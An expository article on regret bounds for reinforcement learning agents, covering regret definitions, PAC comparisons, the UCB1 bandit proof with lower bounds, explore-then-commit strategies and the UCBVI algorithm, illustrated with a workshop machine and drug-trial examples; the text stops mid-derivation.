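# Regret bounds for reinforcement learning agents and what they guarantee in unknown environments

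## Regret and the decision problems in which it is measured

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent repeatedly chooses an action. Its surroundings, the environment, change in response and return a number, the reward, and the agent adjusts its later choices to collect more of it. Because the agent usually does not know at first how the environment works, it collects less reward than it could have with full knowledge. Regret is this shortfall, and a regret bound is a theorem that puts an upper limit on it for a particular learning algorithm and class of environments.

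Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, describes regret as the difference in expected reward between a reference policy and the agent's policy. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The reference policy, or benchmark, is usually the best one available to somebody who already knows the environment.

### The Markov decision process

Most of the theory models the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has $S$ states, $A$ actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a transition rule $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Rewards here lie between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The value of a state under a policy, $V^\pi(s)$,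 is the expected total reward from following the policy $\pi$ starting in $s$.

A machine in a workshop makes a small example, with three states (good, worn, broken) and two actions (run, repair).

| State | Run | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Reward 1; stays good with probability 0.9, becomes worn with probability 0.1 | Reward 0; stays good |
| Worn | Reward 1; stays worn with probability 0.5, breaks with probability 0.5 | Reward 0; becomes good |
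| Broken | Reward 0; stays broken | Reward 0; becomes good with probability 0.1, otherwise stays broken |

Anyone who has this table can work out when to repair the machine. Repairing it as soon as it wears gives ten productive steps on average, then one idle step, so the long-run average reward is 10/11, or about 0.91 a step. Running it until it breaks gives ten productive steps in the good state and two in the worn state, then ten idle steps of repair, for an average of 12/22, or about 0.55. Dynamic programming, a family of methods that compute the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, finds the best policy for any MDP small enough to write out as a table.

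A learning agent does not have the table, so it can discover the downside of running a worn machine only by running it until it breaks. Running it looks attractive at first because it gives an immediate reward of 1, while repair gives none. The agent must therefore balance exploration (trying actions to learn about them) against exploitation (using the action that looks best so far). If it explores too little, it may settle on a poor action, and if it explores too much, it keeps giving up reward for information it no longer needs. Regret measures both kinds of loss on one scale.

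### Three definitions of regret

How to write the shortfall down depends on whether the task restarts, and on how much the distant future counts.

In the episodic setting the agent plays $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, and after every episode the environment returns to a starting state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, use the usual definition:

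$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( V_1^{*}(s_1^k) - V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1^k) \right).$$

Here $s_1^k$ is the state in which episode $k$ starts, $\pi_k$ is the policy the agent follows during that episode, and $V_1^{*}$ is the highest value any policy can reach over the $H$ steps. The benchmark is the best policy for an episode of that length, so its choices can change as the end approaches. In the workshop with $H = 3$, the benchmark repairs a worn machine when three steps remain but runs it when only one or two remain, because a breakdown then affects few steps. If an episode starts with a worn machine, the benchmark earns 2 on average and the run-until-it-breaks policy earns 1.8. An agent that follows the run-until-it-breaks policy for 50 such episodes accumulates a regret of 10, and no more if it plays optimally afterwards.

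Many tasks never restart. For a single run of $T$ steps, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, compare the rewards $r_t$ that the agent actually receives with the optimal average reward $\rho^{*}$:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = T\rho^{*} - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t.$$

The benchmark is the policy with the highest long-run average reward, which in the workshop is the one that repairs early, with $\rho^{*} = 10/11$. An agent that always runs the machine until it breaks loses about 0.36 units of reward a step, or some 364 over 1,000 steps. Because the formula uses received rather than expected rewards, regret depends partly on luck and can even be negative. The benchmark policy's total reward also does not exactly equal $T\rho^{*}$. Jaksch and colleagues put the possible difference in expectation at the order of the diameter, the longest expected time needed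 to get from one state to another. The definition also assumes that $\rho^{*}$ is the same wherever the agent starts, which holds in the workshop because every state can be reached from every other under some policy.

The discounted setting also has no restarts, but it weights rewards by how soon they arrive. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. Murphy interprets $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step, so that $\gamma = 0.99$ corresponds to a life of around 100 steps and $\gamma = 0.9999$ to one of around 10,000. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines regret from the starting state $s_0$ as

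$$\text{Regret}(\gamma) = \max_{\pi'} U^{\pi'}(\gamma) - U^{\pi}(\gamma), \qquad U^{\pi}(\gamma) = (1-\gamma)\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[ \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \right],$$

where the expectation is over runs that begin in $s_0$ and the factor $1-\gamma$ rescales the total so that it lies between 0 and 1. The benchmark is the policy with the highest discounted reward from $s_0$ onward. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a machine that starts out good, repairing early scores 0.91 and running until it breaks scores 0.57, a regret of 0.34. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the benchmark itself would run the worn machine, since the future then hardly counts. So a small discounted regret is only as demanding as the discount factor makes it.

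Not all papers on discounted learning use this definition. For example, *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) compares the agent with the best value obtainable from each state it reaches, which is a more lenient test for an agent that has already entered a bad state.

### Sublinear regret

An agent that never learns loses about the same amount on every step, and its regret grows in proportion to time. The usual minimum requirement on a learning algorithm is sublinear regret, which means that total regret grows more slowly than time and the average loss per step goes to zero. Many of the known bounds grow with the square root of time. Suppose an algorithm has regret of $10\sqrt{T}$:

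| Steps | Total regret | Average regret per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

The average falls by a factor of ten while the total rises by a factor of ten. An agent with sublinear regret can keep making mistakes indefinitely. Under this bound, it may lose another 9,000 units of reward between step 10,000 and step 1,000,000, and the total may keep growing without limit.

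Discounted regret has no $T$ in it, so the requirement is instead that the rescaled regret goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1 and the agent's effective life, $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, gets longer. Dividing the rescaled regret by $1-\gamma$ gives the total. For example, a rescaled regret of 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.9999$ is a loss of 1,000 units over an effective life of 10,000 steps, the same as in the first row of the table.

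### Which environment, and how much luck

A bound must also specify the class of environments for which it holds, such as all MDPs with $S$ states and $A$ actions. Worst-case regret is the largest regret the algorithm can have in any environment in the class. Bayesian regret is the average regret over the class, weighted by a prior probability distribution that expresses how plausible each environment seemed before learning began. A Bayesian bound is often easier to prove but weaker, because average regret can be low even when regret is very high in an environment to which the prior gave little weight.

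Kosoy notes that when $N$ candidate environments are equally likely under the prior, a bound on Bayesian regret implies a bound on worst-case regret that is $N$ times as large. Regret against the optimal expected reward is never negative, so the regret in any single environment cannot exceed the sum over all of them, which is $N$ times the average. With 100 candidates and a Bayesian regret of 5, the worst-case regret is at most 500. This bound is informative only if the maximum possible regret is greater than 500.

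Even in a fixed environment, the outcome varies from run to run because transitions and rewards are random and the algorithm may randomize too. An expected regret bound, $\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(K)] \le F$, limits the average over runs. Under a high-probability bound, $\text{Regret}(K)$ exceeds $F$ with probability at most $\delta$, where $\delta$ is small, such as 0.01, and $F$ usually increases slowly as $\delta$ shrinks. Neither bound rules out a rare run with very high regret. An algorithm with zero regret in 99 runs out of 100 and a regret of 10,000 in the remaining run has an expected regret of only 100, and a high-probability bound with $\delta = 0.01$ doesn't limit regret in the excluded 1% of runs.

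To turn a high-probability regret bound into a bound on expected regret, a proof must account for the runs in which the first bound fails. The argument in *A Fully Problem-Dependent Regret Lower Bound for Finite-Horizon MDPs* (2021) is typical. With $K$ episodes of $H$ steps and rewards of at most 1, regret is at most $KH$ in any run, so if the bound fails with probability at most $2\delta$, the failures add at most $2\delta KH$ to the expected regret. Setting $\delta = 1/K$ reduces this to $2H$, a constant. If $\delta$ instead stays fixed as $K$ grows, expected regret can grow linearly, as *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) proves. For example, if an algorithm has a 1% chance of getting permanently stuck in a bad policy, its expected regret in every later episode is at least 1% of that policy's per-episode regret.

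### Regret, PAC guarantees and the cost of learning

The main alternative to a regret bound is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, which uses a fixed tolerance $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$. One common form limits the number of samples the agent needs before it can output a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Another, which Dann and colleagues use, limits the number of episodes in which the agent's policy is more than $\varepsilon$ worse than the best. Both limits hold with probability at least $1-\delta$.

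A regret bound converts fairly easily into a guarantee on the number of samples needed to learn a good policy. Zhang and colleagues describe the standard reduction, which runs the algorithm for $K$ episodes and then randomly picks one of the $K$ policies it used. That policy's expected shortfall is the average regret per episode. If the regret is $10\sqrt{K}$, the average is $10/\sqrt{K}$, so 10,000 episodes are enough for an expected shortfall of 0.1.

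Converting a PAC guarantee into a regret bound works much less well than the reverse. An algorithm can satisfy a PAC guarantee and still fall $\varepsilon/2 $ short of the optimum in every episode forever. Dann and colleagues point out that many PAC algorithms do this, because they stop learning once they find a policy within the tolerance, so their regret grows linearly. Regret can still be sublinear if the designer knows the number of episodes $K$ in advance and tunes $\varepsilon$ to it. Suppose the guarantee allows on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ poor episodes. Those add up to $H/\varepsilon^2$ to the regret, and the other episodes add up to $\varepsilon K$. Setting $\varepsilon$ near $K^{-1/3}$ balances the two and gives regret of order $K^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 for a million episodes, compared with 1,000 under a square-root bound.

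Dann and colleagues show that no algorithm achieves both sublinear expected regret and a finite PAC bound for small $\varepsilon$ on every problem, even with only two actions and a single state. Suppose one action gives a reward with probability 0.51 and the other with probability either 0.50 or 0.52. In the 0.50 case, a finite limit on errors forces the algorithm to stop trying the second action after finitely many attempts. In the 0.52 case, an unlucky start could then make it stop too, losing 0.01 in expected reward at every later step, so its expected regret grows linearly. Their proposed guarantee, Uniform-PAC, avoids the conflict by bounding regret with high probability rather than in expectation. It limits the number of poor episodes at every tolerance simultaneously, which also implies an ordinary PAC guarantee and convergence to optimal policies with high probability.

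For a reader interested in safety, the important difference between regret and a guarantee about the final policy is that regret includes what happens before the agent has learned. Jaksch and colleagues assess the algorithm while it is learning, unlike research that assesses the learned policy. If two agents in the workshop both arrive at the early-repair policy within 10,000 steps, one after 5 breakdowns and the other after 300, a guarantee about the final policy does not distinguish them. Under the average-reward definition, each cycle that ends in a breakdown adds 8 units of regret (22 steps at 10/11 would have earned 20, and the cycle earned 12), so the two agents have regrets of roughly 40 and 2,400. The difference may not matter much when the agent learns in a simulator. It matters more in Kosoy's examples, an expensive spacecraft and surgery, because no simulation captures every detail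 of the real task and one mistake may lead to a trap, a state from which the lost reward can never be recovered.

Regret is a coarse measure of harm because it adds up losses without recording how they were distributed. Dann and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that learns which drug treatment to prescribe. A few severe complications and a long series of mild side effects can produce the same total regret. A regret bound also allows the worst mistakes to continue forever. An agent that chose the worst treatment in every episode whose number is a perfect square, and the best one otherwise, would have regret proportional to $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes. It would harm 100 patients in the first 10,000 episodes and 1,000 in the first million.

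## How a regret bound is proved in the simplest case, the bandit

The simplest environment in which an agent has to explore is an MDP with one state. Researchers call it a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", and they call its actions arms. On each of $T$ steps the agent pulls one of $A$ arms and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It does not see what the other arms would have paid, and its choice has no effect on later rewards. Arm $a$ pays $\mu(a)$ on average, the best arm pays $\mu^{*}$, and the gap $\Delta(a) = \mu^{*} - \mu(a)$ is the expected loss from pulling arm $a$ once. If the agent pulls arm $a$ a total of $n_T(a)$ times, then

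$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \mu^{*} - \mu(a_t) \right) = \sum_{a} \Delta(a)\, n_T(a).$$

To bound regret, it is therefore enough to limit how often the agent pulls each inferior arm.

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives medical trials as the original application. Suppose a doctor treats a million patients one after another with one of two drugs, where one cures 50% of patients and the other 40%. The gap is 0.1, so each patient who gets the worse drug adds a tenth of a cure to the expected regret. If the doctor tosses a coin for every patient, about half get the worse drug and the expected regret is 50,000 cures.

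Always choosing the drug with the better record so far can also go wrong. Suppose the doctor tries each drug once. With probability 0.2, the better drug fails and the worse one works. The better drug's average then stays at zero while the worse drug's stays above zero, so the doctor never tries the better drug again. This case alone adds about 20,000 to the expected regret, an amount that grows in proportion to $T$. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) splits the regret of such greedy rules into a part that does not depend on $T$ and a part proportional to $T$, which comes from settling on an inferior arm.

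Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a rule that avoids this, called UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"). The agent pulls each arm once and from then on pulls the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat{\mu}(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n(a)}},$$

where $\hat{\mu}(a)$ is the arm's average reward so far, $n(a)$ is the number of times the agent has pulled it and $t$ is the current step. The second term is an exploration bonus, an amount that covers the statistical error in the average. It is large for arms that the agent has rarely tried. The proof below follows Slivkins's version, which simplifies matters by using $\ln T$ in place of $\ln t$.

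### A confidence interval for every arm

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average can stray from the true mean. For $n$ independent rewards between 0 and 1 with mean $\mu$,

$$P\left( |\hat{\mu} - \mu| \ge w \right) \le 2e^{-2nw^2}.$$

Setting $w = \sqrt{2 \ln T / n}$ makes the right-hand side $2/T^4$, so the interval from $\hat{\mu} - w$ to $\hat{\mu} + w$ contains the true mean with probability at least $1 - 2/T^4$. The interval's width, $2w$, is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of pulls. If $T$ is a million, $\ln T$ is about 13.8, and $w$ is about 0.53 after 100 pulls and 0.053 after 10,000.

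Hoeffding's inequality applies to a number of pulls fixed in advance, but UCB1 uses earlier rewards to decide whether to pull an arm again. Slivkins therefore imagines each arm's rewards written on a tape beforehand, so that the $j$-th pull of the arm reads the $j$-th entry. The inequality then applies to the first $j$ entries for each fixed $j$. There are $A$ arms and at most $T$ values of $j$, so the probability that any interval ever fails is at most $AT \times 2/T^4$, which is no more than $2/T^2$ if there are at most $T$ arms. Even if a failure meant a regret of 1 on every step, this would add at most $2/T$ to the expected regret, so the rest of the proof can assume that all the intervals hold.

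### Optimism limits the loss from each pull

Suppose the agent pulls arm $a$ when the best arm is $a^{*}$. Then

$$\mu^{*} \;\le\; \hat{\mu}(a^{*}) + w(a^{*}) \;\le\; \hat{\mu}(a) + w(a) \;\le\; \mu(a) + 2w(a).$$

The outer inequalities hold because both true means lie inside their intervals. The middle one holds because the agent chose the arm with the highest upper limit. Therefore $\Delta(a) \le 2w(a)$, so the expected loss from a pull is at most the width of the chosen arm's interval.

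This strategy is called optimism, because the agent acts as if the best environment still consistent with the data were the true one. The agent loses nothing if its optimistic estimate is correct, and if the estimate is too high, it loses at most the width of the chosen arm's confidence interval, which the pull then narrows. This bound does not depend on the width of the best arm's interval, so the agent can have low regret even while it knows little about the best arm.

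### Adding up the widths

After $i$ pulls, an arm's interval has width $2\sqrt{2 \ln T / i}$. Since $1 + 1/\sqrt{2} + \dots + 1/\sqrt{n}$ is at most $2\sqrt{n}$, the widths over $n$ pulls of one arm add up to at most $4\sqrt{2n \ln T}$. The pulls of all the arms together number $T$, and the sum of their square roots is largest when the agent divides its pulls equally. That gives $A\sqrt{T/A} = \sqrt{AT}$, and so

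$$\text{Regret}(T) \le A + 4\sqrt{2AT \ln T},$$

where the first term covers the initial pull of each arm.

The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) calls this last step a potential argument. Every pull narrows one of only $A$ intervals, so they cannot stay wide for long. The same combination of optimism and a potential argument also works in environments with several states.

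For the doctor, the bound is about 30,000 lost cures. That is not much less than the 50,000 lost by tossing a coin, because the bound has to hold whatever the two cure rates are.

### A sharper bound for large gaps

The inequality $\Delta \le 2\sqrt{2 \ln T / n}$ also gives a limit on the number of pulls. Rearranged, it becomes $n \le 8 \ln T / \Delta^2$. Once the agent has pulled an inferior arm more often than that, the arm's interval is too narrow for the agent to choose it again. Each pull costs $\Delta$, so the arm contributes about $8 \ln T / \Delta$ to regret. Auer and his co-authors prove that the expected regret of UCB1 after any number of steps $T$ is at most

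$$\sum_{a:\, \Delta(a) > 0} \frac{8 \ln T}{\Delta(a)} + \left( 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3} \right) \sum_{a} \Delta(a).$$

The second sum covers rounding and the rare failures of the intervals. The rule uses $\ln t$, so the agent does not need to know $T$ in advance.

With the two drugs, the first sum is $8 \times 13.8 / 0.1$, or about 1,105, and the second adds 0.4. On average, at most about 11,000 of the million patients get the worse drug, and the regret is at most about 1,100 cures instead of 50,000. The constant 8 depends on the bonus. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses a slightly smaller bonus, $\sqrt{1.5 \ln t / n}$, which lowers the constant to 6.

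The size of the gap makes a big difference, as these figures for two arms and a million pulls show:

| Gap | Leading term of the bound, $8 \ln T / \Delta$ | Regret from always pulling the worse arm, $\Delta T$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 221 | 500,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,105 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 11,052 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 110,524 | 1,000 |

For gaps below about 0.0105, the logarithmic bound is vacuous because it exceeds the worst possible loss. Regret is at most the smaller of these two values, which is no more than about 10,500 for any gap. The hardest bandits have gaps of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, up to a logarithmic factor. The agent detects larger gaps quickly, and smaller gaps add little regret even if it never detects them.

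### Why no algorithm can do much better

No algorithm can keep its regret below the order of $\sqrt{T}$ on every bandit. The proof in Slivkins's book compares two bandits so similar that $T$ pulls cannot reliably tell them apart. In the first, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ and arm 2 with probability $1/2$. In the second, the arms are swapped. If $\varepsilon = 1/(4\sqrt{T})$ and $T$ is one million, the probabilities are 0.500125 and 0.5. The share of heads in a million tosses of a fair coin typically misses one half by about 0.0005, four times the difference the agent would have to detect.

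To make this precise, the proof uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\text{KL}(p,q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, which measures how much evidence an observation drawn from $p$ gives, on average, against $q$. The divergence of independent observations adds up. Here, each observation contributes at most $2\varepsilon^2$, and allowing for up to $T$ pulls of each arm, the total is at most $4T\varepsilon^2 = 1/4$. Pinsker's inequality then limits how much the probability of any event $E$ can differ between the two bandits:

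$$2\left( P_1(E) - P_2(E) \right)^2 \le \tfrac{1}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad |P_1(E) - P_2(E)| \le 0.36.$$

Let $E$ be the event that the agent pulls arm 1 on step $t$. A good agent would make $E$ very likely in the first bandit and very unlikely in the second, but the two probabilities can differ by at most 0.36. The probability of a wrong pull, averaged over the two bandits, is therefore at least 0.32. Each wrong pull adds $\varepsilon/2 = 1/(8\sqrt{T})$ to the regret, so the average regret over $T$ steps is at least $0.04\sqrt{T}$, and the agent must have at least that much regret in one of the two bandits. The same kind of argument gives a much larger lower bound on regret when a wrong choice is irreversible, because a single error can then add a fixed amount of regret on every later step.

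With $A$ arms, the agent can pull each arm only about $T/A$ times, so it can fail to detect a gap of order $\sqrt{A/T}$, and the lower bound becomes a constant times $\sqrt{AT}$. Slivkins credits this result to *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002). Apart from constants, the upper bound for UCB1 is larger only by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln T}$, which later algorithms have removed.

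### The Lai–Robbins bound

The lower bound above uses a different pair of bandits for each $T$, with arms that become more alike as $T$ grows. It leaves open whether regret on one fixed bandit could eventually stop growing. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins ruled this out in 1985 for any algorithm that performs reasonably well everywhere, in the sense that its regret on every bandit grows more slowly than any positive power of $T$. Under mild conditions on the rewards, such an algorithm must pull each inferior arm at least about

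$$\frac{\ln T}{\text{KL}(a, a^{*})}$$

times on average when $T$ is large, where the divergence is between the reward distributions of arm $a$ and the best arm. Multiplying by the gap gives that arm's contribution to regret. The theorem needs the condition on the algorithm because, as Slivkins points out, an agent that always pulls arm 1 has no regret at all when arm 1 happens to be best.

A rough argument explains the logarithm. Suppose the doctor gives up on the worse drug after $n$ patients, 40% of whom recovered. If the drug's true cure rate were slightly above 50%, a record this poor would occur with probability about $e^{-n\,\text{KL}}$, and giving up would then add regret proportional to $T$. To keep the product $Te^{-n\,\text{KL}}$ small, $n$ must be at least about $\ln T / \text{KL}$.

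For the two drugs, the divergence is 0.020. The Lai–Robbins formula gives about 690 patients on the worse drug and a regret of 69 cures, compared with the UCB1 bound of 1,105. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer show that most of this difference is avoidable. Their more complicated rule, UCB2, brings the leading constant for each inferior arm as close as desired to $1/(2\Delta)$, one sixteenth of the constant for UCB1. The formula applies only in the limit of large $T$, and some algorithms have lower regret than it gives over shorter runs.

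Lai and Robbins add that any agent performing well on every bandit has to keep pulling inferior arms forever, though more and more rarely. In the medical example, there is no point after which every patient gets the better drug. The conflict that Dann and colleagues found between sublinear expected regret and a finite number of errors has the same cause.

### Committing after a trial period

Many organisations explore in a simpler way. They test each option for a while, pick the winner and stop testing, as companies do when they choose between two website layouts. This is called explore-then-commit. With two arms and $N$ pulls of each, the trial costs at most $N$. If the agent then commits to the wrong arm, the gap is probably at most of order $\sqrt{\ln T / N}$, so the total regret is of order

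$$N + T\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{N}}.$$

The two terms balance when $N$ is about $T^{2/3}(\ln T)^{1/3}$, and regret is then of the same order as $N$. Apart from the logarithm, this rate matches that of a PAC algorithm tuned to a known number of episodes.

No other fixed $N$ gives a better rate. If the arms give rewards of 1 and 0, the trial adds $N$ to the regret. If their mean rewards differ by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, the trial cannot reliably separate them, and the risk of committing to the wrong arm adds expected regret of order $T/\sqrt{N}$. The larger of these two amounts is at least of order $T^{2/3}$ for any $N$. The problem is that the trial's length does not depend on the results. For a million steps, the balanced trial pulls each arm about 24,000 times, even if the gap is 0.5 and UCB1 would need only about 440 pulls of the worse arm.

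Stopping the trial when the evidence is strong enough removes most of this disadvantage, but not all of it. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, worked out the best possible regret for two arms with normally distributed rewards of variance 1. The table gives it for large $T$, as a multiple of $\ln T / \Delta$:

| | Any strategy | Alternate the arms, stop when the evidence suffices, commit | Alternate for a fixed time, commit |
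|---|---|---|---|
| Gap unknown | 2 | 4 | No suitable fixed time exists |
| Gap known | 1/2 | 1 | 4 |

Commitment doubles regret even with the best stopping rule, because the agent cannot switch arms if the chosen one later performs poorly. The doubling depends on the agent alternating evenly between the arms during the trial. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) points out that if the trial could use any sampling rule, a UCB-type strategy that never stopped exploring would also count as explore-then-commit. *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) instead adds a second trial of the rejected arms before the final commitment, aiming to match the best strategies for large $T$.

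Another simple method, epsilon-greedy, picks a random arm with probability $\epsilon$ and the arm with the best average otherwise. With a constant $\epsilon$, regret grows linearly. Reducing $\epsilon$ in proportion to $t^{-1/3}$ gives the same $T^{2/3}$ rate as a fixed trial. Reducing it in proportion to $1/t$ gives logarithmic regret, but Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer can prove this only if the designer knows a lower bound on the gap. In their simulations on seven bandits, this last version was almost always the best when they tuned it well, but it quickly got worse when they did not. A variant of UCB1 that adjusts the bonus to the observed variance did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all their experiments, although they could not prove a regret bound for it.

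### Where the assumptions enter

Hoeffding's inequality requires the rewards of an arm to be independent, or something close to it. Suppose a coin toss on the first day decides whether an arm gives a reward of 0 forever or 1 forever. The arm's mean reward was 0.5 before the toss, but its average will stay at 0 or 1 however many times it is pulled. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer note that the proof works without full independence, as long as the expected next reward from an arm is $\mu(a)$ whatever its past rewards were. The rewards of different arms may depend on each other.

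The inequality also needs a known range for the rewards, as *Scale-Adaptive Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation in Classical Planning* (2023) points out for UCB1. If rewards span a range $c$ instead of 1, the intervals become $c$ times as wide and the logarithmic bound becomes $8c^2 \ln T / \Delta$. This matters most for rare disasters. Suppose a risky arm gives a reward of 1 except for a one-in-10,000 chance of −100,000, while a safe arm always gives 0. The risky arm has a mean of about −9, but an agent has a 90% chance of seeing no disaster in its first 1,000 pulls. If the designer sets $c = 1$ because all the rewards so far were 1, the intervals are far too narrow and the guarantee no longer applies. With the correct range, the bound is true but vacuous, because for a million pulls it exceeds 100 billion, while always pulling the risky arm would give an expected regret of only about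 9 million. A known limit on the spread of the rewards can replace the range, as in the normal distributions that Garivier and colleagues use.

Averaging old and new rewards makes sense only if the environment does not change. Suppose an arm's reward has averaged 0.9 over 100,000 pulls and then drops to 0, while the other arm's reward stays at 0.5. The first arm's average takes another 80,000 pulls to fall to 0.5, so a greedy agent loses 40,000 in reward before it switches. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves that with a single change, epsilon-greedy has a worst-case regret of at least $T/8$ for any $\epsilon$.

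Some algorithms need no statistical assumptions about the rewards. Exp3, for example, chooses arms at random and gives more weight to those that have done well, after correcting for how likely it was to pull each one. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, its expected regret is of order $\sqrt{AT \ln A}$ for any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1 fixed in advance. This regret is measured against the best single arm for the whole run, which may itself do badly for half the time if the best arm changes halfway through.

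The last assumption is that there is only one state. However badly one patient's treatment goes, the next patient is unaffected and both drugs are still available. A wrong pull therefore adds at most 1 to the regret, and the agent can always return to an arm it has neglected. With several states, an action also determines which choices the agent faces next, so the regret from an error includes the reward lost on the way back to a good state.

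## Regret bounds when the task restarts after each episode

The bandit proof extends to environments with several states if the task restarts after every $H$ steps. The agent must now plan, because an action may lead to reward only many steps later, and the proof must now break the loss over an episode into errors about single steps.

In an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions, an agent can evaluate every policy from its records of the $SA$ state–action pairs. This works because many policies take the same action in the same state, and by the Markov property the next state then has the same distribution whichever policy the agent is following. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are only 100 pairs. The agent could in principle treat every policy as an arm and run UCB1 instead, but a policy chooses an action for each state at each of $H$ steps, so there would be $A^{SH}$ arms. With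 20 steps, that number has 280 digits.

The agent has to deliberately head for unfamiliar states over many steps, because adding random actions, as epsilon-greedy does, is not enough. For example, a corridor might offer five actions at each step, of which one leads forward and four lead back to the beginning, with a reward only after 20 correct actions in a row. Random actions would reach that reward about once in 95 trillion episodes.

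### The UCBVI algorithm

Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, do this with an algorithm called UCBVI, for "upper confidence bound value iteration". They assume that the agent knows the rewards and the episode length, and that the transition probabilities are the same at every step of an episode. At the start of episode $k$, the agent goes through these steps:

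1. It estimates each transition probability from its counts. If it has taken action $a$ in state $s$ a total of $n(s,a)$ times and landed in $s'$ on $n(s,a,s')$ of them, then $\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) = n(s,a,s')/n(s,a)$.
2. It computes an exploration bonus for each pair, $b(s,a) = 7HL/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$. Here $L = \ln(5SAT/\delta)$, $T = HK$ is the total number of steps and $\delta$ is the probability with which the guarantee may fail.
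3. It plans backwards from the end of the episode. It sets $V_{k,H+1}(s) = 0$ for every state and then, for $h = H, H-1, \dots, 1$, computes

$$Q_{k,h}(s,a) = \min\Big\{ Q_{k-1,h}(s,a),\; H,\; r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{k,h+1}(s') + b(s,a) \Big\}$$

and $V_{k,h}(s) = \max_a Q_{k,h}(s,a)$. A pair that it has never tried gets the value $H$.

4. It plays the episode, taking the action with the highest $Q_{k,h}$ in each state, and updates its counts.

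The third step is ordinary dynamic programming with a bonus added to each reward, so it takes about as much computation as solving a known MDP. It also carries bonuses back to earlier states. In the corridor, an untried action at the far end has a value of 20, and planning passes that value back, state by state, to the beginning, so the agent walks towards the far end.

The same mechanism makes the agent seek out unknown dangers. Suppose the agent in the workshop has seen a worn machine break, but only on the last step of an episode, so it has never acted on a broken one. Both actions in the broken state still have the maximum value, so the agent has no reason to avoid another breakdown.

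### Why the computed values are optimistic

The first part of the proof shows that, with high probability, $V_{k,h}(s) \ge V_h^{*}(s)$ for every state, step and episode. The notation $PV(s,a)$ means the average of a value function $V$ over the next state under the true probabilities, and $\hat{P}V(s,a)$ means the same average under the estimated ones.

The argument is an induction that runs backwards through the episode. After the last step both values are zero. Now suppose that the claim holds at step $h+1$. Then

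$$r + \hat{P}V_{k,h+1} + b \;\ge\; r + \hat{P}V_{h+1}^{*} + b \;\ge\; r + PV_{h+1}^{*}.$$

The first inequality holds because $V_{k,h+1}$ is at least $V_{h+1}^{*}$. The second holds if the bonus is at least the error $|(\hat{P} - P)V_{h+1}^{*}|$. The right-hand side is the true value of taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, so the computed value of every action is at least its true value, and the claim holds at step $h$ too. Taking the minimum with $H$ and with the previous episode's value preserves the inequality, since both are already upper bounds on the true value.

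Hoeffding's inequality shows that the bonus is large enough. The term $\hat{P}V_{h+1}^{*}(s,a)$ averages $V_{h+1}^{*}$ over the $n$ next states that the agent has observed, and each of these values lies between 0 and $H$. The average therefore differs from its mean by at most about $H/\sqrt{n}$, apart from a logarithmic factor that makes the bound hold for all state-action pairs, steps and counts at once.

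This works only because $V_{h+1}^{*}$ is a fixed function that does not depend on the data. Jaksch and colleagues instead put a confidence region around all $S$ transition probabilities of each state-action pair, which covers every possible value function but adds a factor of $\sqrt{S}$ to the error. Azar and colleagues estimate only one number for each pair and step. With 20 states, avoiding the extra factor reduces the leading term by a factor of about 4.5.

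### From the whole episode to single steps

Since $V_{k,1}$ is at least $V_1^{*}$, the regret of episode $k$ is at most $V_{k,1}(s_1) - V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1)$, the difference between the value that the agent computed for its policy and the policy's true value. Both values refer to the same action at each step, so the reward cancels and

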